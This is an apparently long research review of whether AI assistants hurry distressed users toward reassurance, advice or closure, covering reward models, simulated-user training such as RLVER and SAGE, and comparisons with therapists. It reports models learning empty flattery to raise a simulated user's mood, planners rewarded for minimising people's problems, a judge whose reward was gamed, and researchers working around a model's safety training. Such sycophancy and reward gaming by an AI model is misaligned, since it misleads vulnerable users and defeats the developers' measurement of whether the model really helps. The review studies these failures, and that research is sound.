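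Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment. These datasets are useful because the person rating the replies had usually written the message, whereas a paid rater would have to imagine, for example, having lost a father. They trained each model repeatedly on different portions of the data, then tested which features of the replies predicted whether the model would pick the one the person had chosen.

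On PRISM pairs not used to train the reward models, the most influential feature was which of the 21 language models had written the reply, followed by length and complexity. Emotional tone mattered less than half as much as length and complexity, and sycophancy hardly mattered. The reward models had learned that people usually prefer longer, more elaborate replies, and favoured them even where people had preferred something short.

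The reward models judged some pairs correctly mainly when they had trained on those same pairs, and otherwise tended to choose wrongly. In these pairs, the person had typically chosen a very brief reply, sometimes a single word. This may be the paper's most relevant finding for distress conversations, because it suggests that a reward model can undervalue a brief reply that people liked. Even if bereaved users preferred the reply "What is the nothing like?", it could lose to the list of coping steps during training.

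Some of those one-word replies may have been answers to factual questions, so they are weak evidence about replies like a counsellor's "I see". The reward models were also small, and agreed with people's choices only 63% of the time on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. But the finding supports the explanation that assistants rush to comfort people because training favours long replies. Language-model judges that give brief replies lower scores would also favour long ones.

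Verhoeven and colleagues also labelled what each reply was doing in the conversation, using a scheme of 23 dialogue acts designed for spoken exchanges between people and machines. Two of the labels should be informative here: closing a conversation and back-channelling (listeners' signals such as "mm hm"). Together, the 23 acts had about as much influence as emotional tone in PRISM, and a little less in Community Alignment.

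That figure measures how much the acts mattered as a group, and doesn't show whether a closing raises or lowers a reply's score. The labelling would also miss most closings, because it covered only the user's message and the first sentence of the reply, while a closing such as "Be gentle with yourself tonight, and I'm here if you need me" normally comes in the last sentence. A reply that opened with sympathy and then ended the conversation would count as sympathy.

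### The missing comparison

Nobody has measured whether a reward model scores the same distress conversation higher when it ends on relief. This would be fairly easy to test with a public reward model. A researcher could take many conversations like the one about the father and write three versions of the assistant's last reply, equally warm and equally long, ending on hope, a resigned remark or an open question. The resigned version would help show whether the reward model favours relief in particular or any remark that sounds final.

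Changing the user's last message as well, so that they say they feel better in one version and are still upset in another, could give misleading results for an ordinary reward model. When developers fit such a model, only the score differences between replies to the same message matter, so a higher score after "thanks, that helps" might mean nothing. Testing whether a reward favours users who end up happier requires one that scores the user's state directly or is fitted to comparisons between whole conversations.

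## Training a model on a simulated user's final mood

A developer could score how the user feels when a conversation ends and train the assistant to raise that score. Real users seldom report how they feel, so researchers have used language models to simulate them. In the most direct test so far, *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) trained a small model on the final mood of simulated users. The model moved away from problem-solving and toward empathy and praise, which suggests that rewarding a good final mood doesn't always teach models to hurry. But these simulated users came wanting a heart-to-heart talk, which probably explains much of the result.

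### How the simulated user works

The simulated user comes from SAGE, a system for testing chatbots introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). A language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, plays a character with a persona (name, age, job, hobbies, way of speaking), an account of what has gone wrong, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that it must not reveal outright. The character also has a mood score from 0 to 100.

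After each reply, the model infers what the chatbot meant to express, whether that fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking and how it feels about the reply. The model then raises or lowers the score by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message to match. The character can say thank you and goodbye when the score reaches 100, and it leaves the conversation if the score gets very low.

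"Mood" is a loose name for this score, which the prompt defines as whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". Someone could enjoy talking about their father and still grieve just as much afterwards.

Wang and colleagues turned the last score into the reward:

r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the score after the final turn, T. A conversation that ends at 80 earns 0.8, whether the score rose steadily or fell to 20 along the way. (The paper also mentions using the current score at intermediate turns, but it describes the final score as the reward for the entire dialogue.) The main text gives a limit of ten turns, while an appendix says eight.

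In principle, this reward allows a user to feel worse partway through the conversation, but the turn limit restricts how much worse. Suppose a user starts at 50 and has eight turns. If the assistant spends the first turn on a question that leaves the score unchanged, the score can still reach 100. If the score instead falls by 10 points in each of the first two turns, the remaining six can raise it from 30 to 90 at most.

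The prompt reinforces the reward by telling the model that it is chatting with a friend and that its goal is "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer".

What improves the friend's mood depends on the hidden intention. The 500 training scenarios use eight of them:

| What the simulated user secretly wants | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 |
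| Guidance in reflecting on what happened and growing from it | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problem | 66 |
| Deep empathy with their feelings, not just comfort | 64 |
| Someone who listens closely while they pour out their feelings | 63 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that will really help | 58 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

Only 58 users want advice, and none simply wants to be soothed. About a quarter want praise or want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

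### What the model learned

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with no special training in emotional support. They tried two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and trained some versions to write out their reasoning before each reply. They tested every version on 100 new scenarios with the same eight intentions. The benchmark score is the average final mood.

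| Version | Benchmark score | Conversations ending at 100 | Conversations ending below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, no written reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best version came close to Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4, and lost little of its ability in mathematics.

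The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in the model's replies. In the best version, "deep empathy" became about eight times as common and praise also increased, while advice stayed rare. Early in training, advice lowered the simulated user's mood by about 4 points on average, but by the end, advice improved the user's mood. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned when and how to give advice. They also placed each version on a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy). The versions with written reasoning ended at about +4. The untrained model was at −4.50, or possibly −3.33, since the paper is inconsistent about which of its two coordinates measures empathy.

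Another of their measures relates more directly to hurrying. A language model graded how well each version guided the conversation, using a scale that gives lower scores for abrupt shifts to advice while the user is still venting. Every version trained with the ordinary simulated user scored higher than the original model. This is some evidence that a final-mood reward can make a model less hasty, at least as graded by a language model.

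The strategy counts are weaker evidence than they look because they leave out most of the behaviour relevant to premature closure. SAGE's original list of 24 strategies includes questions, comforting words, general advice and suggestions for relaxing. The shorter list used for these results omits all four and counts advice only when it is specific to the user's situation. A model could therefore have reassured users sooner and asked them fewer questions without the published curves showing it. "Deep empathy" is also a generous label. It covers agreeing with the user's view by saying one would feel the same, and telling a story about a similar experience, which a language model would have to invent.

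Praise may be a shortcut to improving the user's mood. In a sample conversation, the user says that their idea went down badly in a meeting, and secretly wants praise and support. The version without written reasoning offers to help improve the pitch, but the user keeps hinting that they would prefer encouragement. Eventually it tells them "you've got a solid idea, really sharp stuff", though they have never said what the idea was. The version with written reasoning praises the user sooner and calls their behaviour leadership, also without asking about the idea. Both users end up feeling better, which is what the training rewards, but the replies are closer to flattery than to understanding.

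Wang and colleagues argue that their "verifiable" rewards are harder to exploit than an ordinary reward model's scores. "Verifiable" here means only that each change in the simulated user's mood follows from written reasoning that anyone can inspect. They also show that replies didn't simply get longer, which rules out one kind of exploit but doesn't rule out empty praise.

### Written reasoning and a more reserved user

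Written reasoning raised the score under PPO from 61.7 to 79.2. Judges rated the version with reasoning higher for empathy and for insight into what troubled the user, while the version without it did better at crafting solutions. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained without reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "You're not alone". A model that first writes down what the user might be feeling may be less likely to offer stock comfort, but it can also write down a wrong guess and act on it. In the same sample conversation, the user's first message said only that colleagues and the boss weren't keen on the idea. The model replied that being shut down in front of everyone had hurt in a more personal way. The simulated user went along with this, whereas Eve, the grieving therapy client, had mocked an interpretation that was true.

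The researchers also trained versions with a more reserved simulated user, which hid its intention more strictly and warmed only to replies that addressed it. When both users were given the same sample replies, the reserved user's mood rose after 33.1% of them, against 52.4% for the ordinary user. The models trained with the reserved user performed worse than the ordinary versions. With PPO, the version with written reasoning scored 66.4 on the usual benchmark, and the one without scored 19.8. They also did worse than the ordinary versions when tested with the reserved user.

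Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives too little positive feedback for a weak model to discover what works. They note that the ordinary user may respond well to general encouragement even when it wanted something else. That makes learning easier, but it also lets the model earn points before it has found out what is wrong. The bereaved user who writes only that they feel nothing is probably more like the reserved user.

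### The result depends on what the simulated user enjoys

The formula r = e_T / 100 favours neither patience nor haste. If the bereaved user were one of these characters and secretly wanted someone to listen, the list of coping steps would lower their mood, and the model would learn to hold back such advice. If they secretly wanted practical advice, the same list would raise their mood, and an open question might irritate them. The model is never shown the user's intention, so over many conversations it learns whatever suits the mix of users in its training.

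SAGE's mix of simulated users favours people who want to talk. The prompt tells every simulated user that it has come for a deep, sincere exchange and should satisfy its emotional needs through talking, so an assistant that ended the conversation after two messages would frustrate the user.

The scores also depend on which language model plays the user. Zhang and colleagues tried four models in that role and found that the average score across the chatbots they tested rose from 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 to 64.8 with GPT-4o. In spot checks, GPT-4o rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave low marks to generic comfort that didn't analyse the problem. The four still ranked the chatbots in much the same order, with correlations of 0.84 or more. That agreement matters more for a benchmark than for training, because training would push a model toward whatever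 its particular simulated user overrates. Had Tencent used GPT-4o, the same reward might well have taught the model to offer reassurance early, though nobody has run that comparison.

Firmer evidence shows that systems pick up the preferences of simulated users. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, studied dialogue planners, which choose a strategy for each turn and leave a language model to write the words. They tried three language models in each of three roles: the supporter, the user and a critic that judges success. In emotional support, changing the model that played the user greatly changed the planners' choices. The choices before and after the swap scored only 0.1 to 0.3 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Giving the simulated users more varied personalities did not make the planners' choices more balanced.

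The researchers then added some bad strategies to the planners' options, including interrupting, minimising the problem and telling the person what to do. A conversation counted as a success if the simulated help-seeker felt better, or considered the problem resolved, by the end. As training went on, the planners chose the bad strategies more often, and those that directed people or minimised their problems tended to succeed more. In this experiment, a reward for feeling better did teach systems to hurry people, though only simulated ones. The researchers had supplied the bad strategies and worked around the language model's safety training to make it carry them out, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant would discover them unaided.

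Tencent's model and these planners had almost the same target, a user who feels better at the end. Yet advice stayed rare with Tencent's model, while bossiness helped the planners. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but the simulated user is a plausible cause.

### Whether the gains carry over to anyone else

Neither the training nor the main tests measured a real person's feelings. A language model played the user, and usually the same model also labelled the strategies. Training and testing used the same simulator. SAGE's validation is also partly circular. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between its mood scores and an established questionnaire about helping relationships, but DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire based on the simulated user's thoughts.

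To check the simulator against human judgment, Zhang and colleagues had four annotators read 100 conversation excerpts and say whether the user's mood should go up or down. The annotators agreed with SAGE 85.3% of the time on average. That suggests the simulator's reactions look sensible to onlookers, but it doesn't show that a person in distress would have reacted that way or how they would feel the following week.

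A later retest suggests much of the improvement is specific to this kind of simulated user. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used three newer models as judges. On SAGE's benchmark, the RLVER model scored 46.5, 53.1 and 65.0, far above the untrained model's 9.1, 7.6 and 31.9. On EQ-Bench 3, which tests emotional intelligence through role-play and transcript analysis, it gained less than two points under two judges and nothing under the third. On EMPA, another test with simulated users, it beat the untrained model under one judge and did slightly worse under the others.

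### Rewards that try to avoid the problem

The same paper replaces the mood score with a new checklist for each turn, written by a separate model. That model learned from people's choices between replies, and it gives most weight to validating feelings early on and to understanding the problem later. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds compared replies without knowing which model had written them. They chose the checklist-trained model's replies 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% of the time, and a third system's the rest of the time.

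This is roughly the order that many of the clinical studies support, but the switch comes at about the eighth turn, and the training conversations are only eight turns long. The new model also reframed problems more and gave less advice than RLVER did. These totals can't show whether the reframing came too early.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, kept a reward for the simulated user's final state but limited how much cheerfulness can earn. They track distress and trust separately, and each scenario has a realistic target for both, which they describe as "not a perfect emotional endpoint". Progress on each measure earns

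f = (final − start) / (target − start), up to a maximum of 1

and the reward is a weighted average of the two. (Moving the wrong way earns a negative score.) Suppose distress starts at 80 and the target is 40. Ending at 60 earns 0.5 on that measure and ending at 40 earns 1, but ending at 10 also earns just 1, so the assistant gains nothing by pushing a grieving person to sound happy.

However, Zhu and colleagues also reward each turn for lowering distress or raising trust, to help the model learn which replies worked. That could bring back the pressure to hurry. When Eve finally began to cry, her distress would presumably have jumped, and the therapist's unhurried remark just before would have lost points unless Eve's trust rose enough to offset this. A reward based only on her final mood would have ignored the jump if she had recovered by then.

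In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) dropped the user's mood from the reward. Their model, an AI companion from NatureSelect, earns a point when a trained judge prefers its reply to a reference reply. The judge first infers from the conversation what the user needs now, on the grounds that people are often wrong about what kind of support they want. For instance, someone who usually likes enthusiasm may prefer calm, practical help when under stress. A second judge rewards replies that sound human. When the team tried leading general-purpose models as this second judge, the reward kept rising while the replies became strange, so they trained their own judge.

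They also criticise SAGE for having one model both play the user and score the conversation. In their own tests, the model that plays the user doesn't know the scoring criteria.

This design could penalise a hopeful reply that comes too soon, even if the user would have thanked the assistant for it, but only if the judge can detect bad timing. The judge was trained mainly on examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and graded and human annotators checked. It is given only the conversation up to that reply, not the user's response to it.

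## Whether assistants move to comfort and advice sooner than counsellors

Language models answer distressed people at much greater length than trained counsellors do. In studies that counted questions, advice and reassurance, the models also asked fewer questions and gave more advice and reassurance. Showing that they advise and reassure too *soon* is harder, because most studies compare single replies, and a long reply can contain questions, reassurance and advice together. The result also depends on which humans the models are compared with. In one experiment, untrained people gave more practical suggestions than a chatbot did.

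### Brief replies that let the client go on

Counsellors sometimes give only a minimal response, such as "mm-hm", "I see" or "that sounds difficult", which shows attention and lets the client continue. Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, counted these responses in seven collections of counselling dialogue, three with human counsellors and four written by language models.

| Collection | Setting | Counsellor turns | Minimal responses |
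|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI | English, transcripts of face-to-face sessions | 4,859 | 20.7% |
| KokoroChat | Japanese, typed role-play with trained counsellors | 237,735 | 4.8% |
| PsyDial-D4 | Chinese, typed online counselling | 90,031 | 4.0% |
| Four synthetic collections | English and Chinese | 911,276 | under 0.01% (74 turns) |

In the typed collections, which are the fairer comparison for a chat assistant, human counsellors wrote something fuller than a brief reply like "I see" more than nine times in ten. So an assistant that rarely says "I see" isn't far from normal practice, although one that never says it is missing something counsellors do.

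Qi's count leaves out short questions such as "What is the nothing like?" The synthetic counsellors asked many questions, and in one of the Chinese collections 67% of their turns ended with a question mark. Qi suspects they follow a formula of empathy and then a question, and cites a review that links frequent questioning to clients finding the therapist less empathetic. A model that learned this formula would probably question the bereaved user at every turn, which is a different fault from consoling them too soon.

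Qi then picked 883 moments at which a human counsellor had given a minimal response, and had models write the reply instead. Qi tested GPT-5.4, one of the strongest commercial models at the time, in Chinese and Japanese. When told only to act as a professional counsellor, it never gave a minimal response in either language, and its Chinese replies were about 25 times as long as the counsellors'. When told to prefer minimal responses while the client was still describing feelings or experiences, it gave them 97% of the time in Chinese and 82% in Japanese.

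Qi concludes that strong models can produce minimal responses but struggle to judge when they are appropriate. The default results support this, but the results with the instruction are weak evidence about judgement. Every test moment was one where a counsellor had kept quiet, so a model that answered "I see" to everything would have scored 100%. Nobody tested whether GPT-5.4 would have said more when the client needed more. Minimal responses may also suit a chat app less well than a counselling session, because someone who types a long message and gets back only "mm-hm" might reasonably wonder whether the app is working.

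There is some evidence that the habit comes from example replies. A Japanese version of Llama gave minimal responses at under 3% of the test moments. Qi fine-tuned the same model on KokoroChat, leaving out the conversations used in the test, and the rate rose to 83%. This fine-tuning used no preference data, so imitation alone made the difference. Two Chinese models trained on synthetic counselling gave almost no minimal responses. But a third, trained on PsyDial's human counsellors, had a rate of only 13%, so training on human examples doesn't guarantee a high rate.

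### How automatic judges score a brief reply

Qi also tested whether brevity affects how language models grade replies. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scored the quality of each reply using a rubric from earlier research that covers comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. The highest possible average is 2.25. The two models also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how likely each reply was to interrupt the client.

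| Who wrote the reply | Quality, Chinese | Interruption, Chinese | Quality, Japanese | Interruption, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 by default | 2.23 | 3.62 | 2.12 | 2.81 |
| GPT-5.4 told to prefer minimal responses | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Human counsellors | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Judges gave GPT-5.4's default replies in Chinese almost full marks for quality, but also thought them fairly likely to cut the client off. They rated the human counsellors about as low on quality as the model's imitations of them. For authenticity, they gave the model's default replies 2.97 out of 3 and the human counsellors 0.59.

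Some of this follows from the rubric, because a reply like "mm-hm" will score poorly if comprehensiveness earns points. The judges also saw all the replies to a message together, which probably made the short ones look worse. A language model estimated the interruption score, which may largely reflect length. Quality and interruption had a correlation of 0.89 across the combinations of model and dataset, as one would expect if both scores mostly rise with the number of words.

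Even if the scores mostly measure length, a developer who used this rubric as a reward would train the assistant to take over the conversation, although no rater had asked for quick relief. Verhoeven and colleagues found a similar problem in reward models, which undervalued very brief replies that people had chosen. Qi didn't train a model on these scores, and no clients or counselling experts judged the replies.

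### Advice where therapists would ask

Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) wrote two cases, each as a series of messages, for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*. In one, the user's parents and girlfriend are in conflict. In the other, a user with depression and social anxiety becomes suicidal. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to each message, as did the May 2024 versions of seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika.

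| Average over both cases | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Invited the user to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explained something about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the user did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured the user | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The therapists almost never reassured anyone. The chatbots named the user's emotions exactly as often as the therapists did. When the therapists read transcripts from three of the chatbots, they praised the validation and empathy but objected to what followed. One said of a suggestion to do something relaxing that it "feels dismissive to me". Another pointed out that nobody had asked whether the user had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. A third compared Replika to a trainee who is eager to help and so tells clients what to do, which is close to the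 righting reflex that motivational interviewers warn about.

In the suicidal case, the therapists found the chatbots too tentative, the opposite of their complaint in the first case. They wanted firm instructions and blunt questions about plans and means. Making chatbots less directive everywhere would therefore make their responses in the suicidal case worse, even though it would fix the first.

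The script limits what the study can show because the next message was the same whatever anyone had written, so nobody answered a good question or objected to bad advice. The therapists also took only 20 minutes on average for both cases, and they may have been brief partly because they wanted to finish.

### What better therapists did differently

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, offers a standard for judging such differences. It introduced BOLT, a system that labels what a therapist does in each turn, and first applied it to 259 motivational interviewing sessions that experts had classed as high or low quality. Therapists in the high-quality sessions reflected the client's emotions 8.3 percentage points more often and solved problems 9.2 points less often. They also began reflecting emotions about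 five turns earlier.

Chiu and colleagues then had four models play the therapist. GPT-4 offered problem-solving 31.9 points more often than the average human therapist, well above the rate in even the poor sessions. The smallest model, Llama 2 13B, exceeded the average by only 8.5 points. GPT-4 also asked fewer questions about experiences and emotions. When clients shared negative feelings, it offered problem-solving 18.1 points more often than the average therapist.

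In other ways the models resembled the better therapists. All four reflected clients' emotions more than average. They reflected clients' needs and strengths even more often than the good therapists did, perhaps too often. On this evidence, the models acknowledged the feeling and then gave advice in the same reply.

BOLT is unusual in measuring when each behaviour first appears, and those results are weaker than the overall frequencies suggest. GPT-4 first offered problem-solving only 0.5 turns earlier than the average therapist, and Llama 2 70B did so 0.9 turns earlier. Both models moved to planning 2.5 to 3 turns earlier. But anything a model does more often will tend to appear sooner by chance, so an early first appearance doesn't necessarily mean that the model is rushing the conversation.

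BOLT has a category called normalising, which is close to reassuring someone that what they feel is normal. GPT-4 did this 24.9 points more often than the average therapist, but started one turn later. This is evidence that GPT-4 reassures too much, but not that it reassures too soon.

The system has other weaknesses. Its labels for therapists' behaviour were only moderately accurate, averaging 57.7% across the categories on a measure where 100% is perfect. Another language model simulated the clients in the full conversations. Motivational interviewing is also unusually strict about advice, and a cognitive behavioural therapist would consider some of the same problem-solving part of the job. Chiu and colleagues suggest that preference training is a likely cause of the assistants' problem-solving, because it rewards the helpfulness of the next reply, but they didn't test this.

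### Relying on the same few strategies

A model might also advise or reassure too early because it responds in much the same way whatever the person has just said. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, studied this in ESConv, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers played people seeking and giving support. Each supporting turn is labelled with its strategy. They found that models often picked the wrong strategy and markedly preferred particular ones, and that a strong preference made the support worse.

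"Wrong" here means different from what the crowdworker did, which may not be what a counsellor would do. A fixed preference also isn't the same as haste, since a model that always asked a question would be just as biased but wouldn't be rushing to comfort.

Later work suggests that the strategies models favour include comfort. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares human supporters with several families of models, sorted replies into 15 strategies. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, while people used the strategies more evenly. The models' replies sounded consistently warm but were often less personal.

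There is less agreement about where the preference comes from. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, attribute it to what models learn during pretraining, before developers teach them to be assistants. They had a model answer each conversation several times and checked how often it chose the labelled strategy. They then rewarded consistent answers where the model was sometimes or always right, and varied answers where it was always wrong. This worked better than the methods they compared it with, but it doesn't confirm that pretraining is the cause, because rewarding variety might reduce a preference whatever had caused it.

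A model that chooses a better strategy must still know when to change it. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) observes that existing methods mostly guide a model through its prompt or a judgement of the whole dialogue, which gives it little help in deciding whether the person's latest message calls for a new strategy. A grieving user who has just begun to explain their numbness needs a different reply from one who has finished, and a model trained this way gets little practice in telling the two apart.

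### Optimism that doesn't fit

None of the studies so far looked specifically at hope that is out of place. Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, did, using 745 Reddit posts. They called posts about relationships and general advice "mild" and posts from forums on grief and stress "severe". For each post they compared the highest-ranked human reply with one from a language model, and annotators marked three faults:

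- Dismissive replies brush the concern aside ("stop overthinking").
- Minimising replies play it down with generic comfort or advice.
- Unrealistic replies promise too much.

In severe cases, the model's replies were dismissive more often than people's (15.4% against 7.0%), and the model also minimised somewhat more often (33.0% against 26.8%). In mild cases, people minimised more often than the model (56.8% against 19.4%). Unrealistic optimism was rare in all cases, appearing in about 0.5% of replies from either source in severe ones.

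These results need a lot of caution. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny, and larger assistants may behave quite differently. Annotators agreed closely about mild cases but poorly (0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) about severe ones, which matter most here. Almajed and ALdayel also report that 56.8% of people's replies to mild posts were minimising and that 64.2% had no fault at all, which can't both be true of the same replies.

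They also fine-tuned two versions of each of two larger models, one on strongly emotional replies and the other on flatter ones. Training on the strongly emotional replies tended to produce more minimising. If that result holds, a developer who collects warm examples could end up teaching a model to play down people's troubles. But these labels came from an automatic classifier that was not very accurate.

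### When the humans are untrained

Most people who don't talk to an assistant will talk to a friend or relative, if anyone. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) compared AI with people like these and found nearly the opposite on advice. Participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a written reply. Those who got an AI reply felt more heard, but less so if they believed it came from an AI. Outside raters found that the AI replies offered more emotional support, without the excess of practical suggestions found in the human replies.

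The way the experiment obtained its replies probably matters a great deal. cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a course page that revisits the data, explains that the researchers had other participants write the human replies and asked them to make the person feel understood. The AI was Bing Chat, which was told to respond empathetically and match the typical length of the human replies. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do when asked for empathy at a limited length, but not what Bing Chat would have done by default.

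Taken with the study by Scholich and colleagues, this suggests that a chatbot may give more advice than a therapist but less than an ordinary well-meaning person. That would fit the idea that models picked up the habit of giving advice from human conversation. It would also mean that some users who switch from a friend to an assistant get less unrequested advice. The emotional support that raters liked could still include early reassurance, since the reported result doesn't separate acknowledging a feeling from telling someone things will be all right.

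Advice can sometimes help. The University of Manchester release *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants, in which specific suggestions made support more effective whether a person or an AI had written it. Adding or removing a sentence of validation made no difference. The situations were everyday ones, such as losing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The problem was clear from the start, so asking questions would have revealed little. The example of the father's death is different because the user hasn't yet said what troubles them about feeling nothing.

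### Separating hurry from length

A model that writes three or four times as much as a therapist will give more advice even if advice makes up the same share of its text. Dividing the averages from Scholich and colleagues by word count roughly corrects for this. Per thousand words, therapists made about 7.6 suggestions and chatbots about 5.2. Therapists invited the user to elaborate about 17 times, compared with 2.4 for chatbots, but chatbots still offered reassurance about twice as often.

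The correction is imperfect, because the coders labelled whole messages and a reply with ten tips may have counted only once. Length could still explain much of the extra advice, but not why the chatbots asked so few questions. GPT-4's shortage of questions in BOLT is consistent with this. An assistant could write 300 words and still leave the subject open by ending with a real question, or it could close the subject with just "You'll be fine. Try to get some sleep."

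The studies also measure different forms of premature closure:

| Study | Early reassurance | Early reframing | Unrequested advice | Evidence about timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately | Judges' guesses about interruption |
| Chiu and colleagues | Normalising | Not directly | Problem-solving and planning | Turn of first use |
| Scholich and colleagues | Reassurance | Not directly | Suggestions | Therapists' comments |
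| Almajed and ALdayel | Dismissing and minimising | Themes such as "this will pass" | Generic advice, as part of minimising | None |
| Yin and colleagues | Part of emotional support | Not separately | Practical suggestions | None |

*HEART* is mainly relevant to reassurance, while the bias that Kang and colleagues measured doesn't correspond to any one form of hurrying. None of these studies counts attempts to end the conversation. Most also don't record whether the person wanted advice, though Chi and colleagues divided their sample into posts where people vent and posts where they ask what to do.

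The most direct recent evidence on whether assistants hurry people comes from experts' impressions. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) examined how models respond when the relationship between client and therapist has gone wrong. The experts often found the right elements in the replies, including validation and next steps. Their most common concern was that the models went from acknowledging the problem to solving it without engaging with the client's emotions. One said that a chatbot kept pushing when "this person really wants to give the back story". They also complained that models assumed what the client felt instead of asking. These comments describe premature closure well, but they don't show how often it happens.

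### What a prompt can change

Instructions can change much of this default behaviour. When Chiu and colleagues rewrote GPT-4's prompt to encourage questions about the client's experiences, the share of its replies containing such a question rose from 29.9% to 57.0%. Problem-solving fell from 47.6% to 26.5% when a prompt discouraged it. The same approach had little effect on GPT-3.5, whose problem-solving fell from 40.1% to 39.2%. GPT-5.4 followed instructions almost perfectly in Qi's Chinese test, which suggests that newer models are easier to steer.

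Few distressed people will write a prompt telling the assistant to ask more or say less, so in practice the developer decides whether to include one. Giving the assistant the same instruction for every user would not suit someone who has explained everything and wants help with tomorrow's funeral. To avoid this, the assistant would have to notice from the user's messages that they are ready to move on, and whether it can do so was not tested with any of these prompts.

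## How feelings change over whole conversations

If assistants hurry distressed people toward relief, people's language should become more positive early and steadily, with few of the setbacks that occur when two people talk. Researchers call the path of measured feeling over a conversation an emotional arc. The arcs they have measured with assistants tend to rise, though only slightly in the largest study. But nobody seems to have compared assistants with human listeners helping similar people over conversations of the same length. A rise is also hard to interpret, because people's language can become more cheerful for reasons unrelated to feeling better.

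### The first and last messages to Claude

Anthropic has the most data, from 131,484 affective conversations with Claude in April 2025. Its sentiment analysis excluded roleplay and conversations with fewer than six user messages. A small Claude model rated what users wrote on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Anthropic converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to +1, spaced 0.5 apart, and compared each user's first three messages with their last three. The average score rose slightly in coaching, counselling, companionship and relationship advice conversations.

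Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) gives the full distribution of changes, which has a single peak near zero and leans slightly positive. No change was the most common result, and large swings in either direction were unusual, so the average does not seem to combine one group that cheered up a lot with another that felt much worse. If Claude strongly pushed everyone toward cheerfulness, and users went along with it, the shift would probably be bigger.

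Even the small rise may not mean that people felt better. Anthropic warns that users may describe a problem in their first messages, which makes those messages look negative, and then discuss it in more neutral language. The scoring instructions make this likely, because the model had to ignore the subject, judge only the feeling expressed, and choose "neutral" if there was no clear sign of feeling.

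Suppose the user whose father died begins with these three messages:

- "My father died three weeks ago and it's awful, I feel nothing."
- "I'm scared there's something wrong with me."
- "I hate it when people ask how I am."

Each would probably count as negative, or −0.5. The assistant suggests dealing with the paperwork first, and the conversation ends like this:

- "Do I need the original death certificate?"
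- "How long does the bank usually take?"
- "Right, I'll ring them on Monday."

None of these expresses a feeling, so each scores 0. The change is

0 − (−0.5) = +0.5

The user is just as scared as before but has stopped talking about it. The score would have risen by the same amount if the conversation had eased the fear and then turned to the bank. The score can also fall when something useful happens. If the user had opened with a flat "My father died three weeks ago" and ended with "I miss him so much it hurts", the score would have fallen by about 0.5, although a therapist might be glad to hear the second sentence.

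A more worrying consequence of the rule about tone is that a suicidal person who became calm could be scored as having improved. The scoring instructions include the example "I feel such peace thinking about death", which the model was to rate as positive. That rating does make sense for a measure of expressed sentiment.

The sample also excludes conversations shorter than six messages, so it misses the most abrupt cases of premature closure, such as someone who mentions a death, gets a list of coping steps and leaves after two messages. Comparing only the start and end of a conversation can't show what happened in between. A user who cried halfway through and recovered could get the same score as one who never mentioned the loss again.

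### A chatbot compared with a journal

Asking people how they feel avoids some of these problems. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), Heffner, Qin and colleagues had 334 people talk to GPT-4 about three assigned topics each, for about five minutes per topic. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on similar topics. The topics ranged from gratitude to guilt and depression, and everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each one. People who chatted rated themselves happier than people who journaled on nine of the twelve shared topics, and the difference was largest for the most unpleasant ones.

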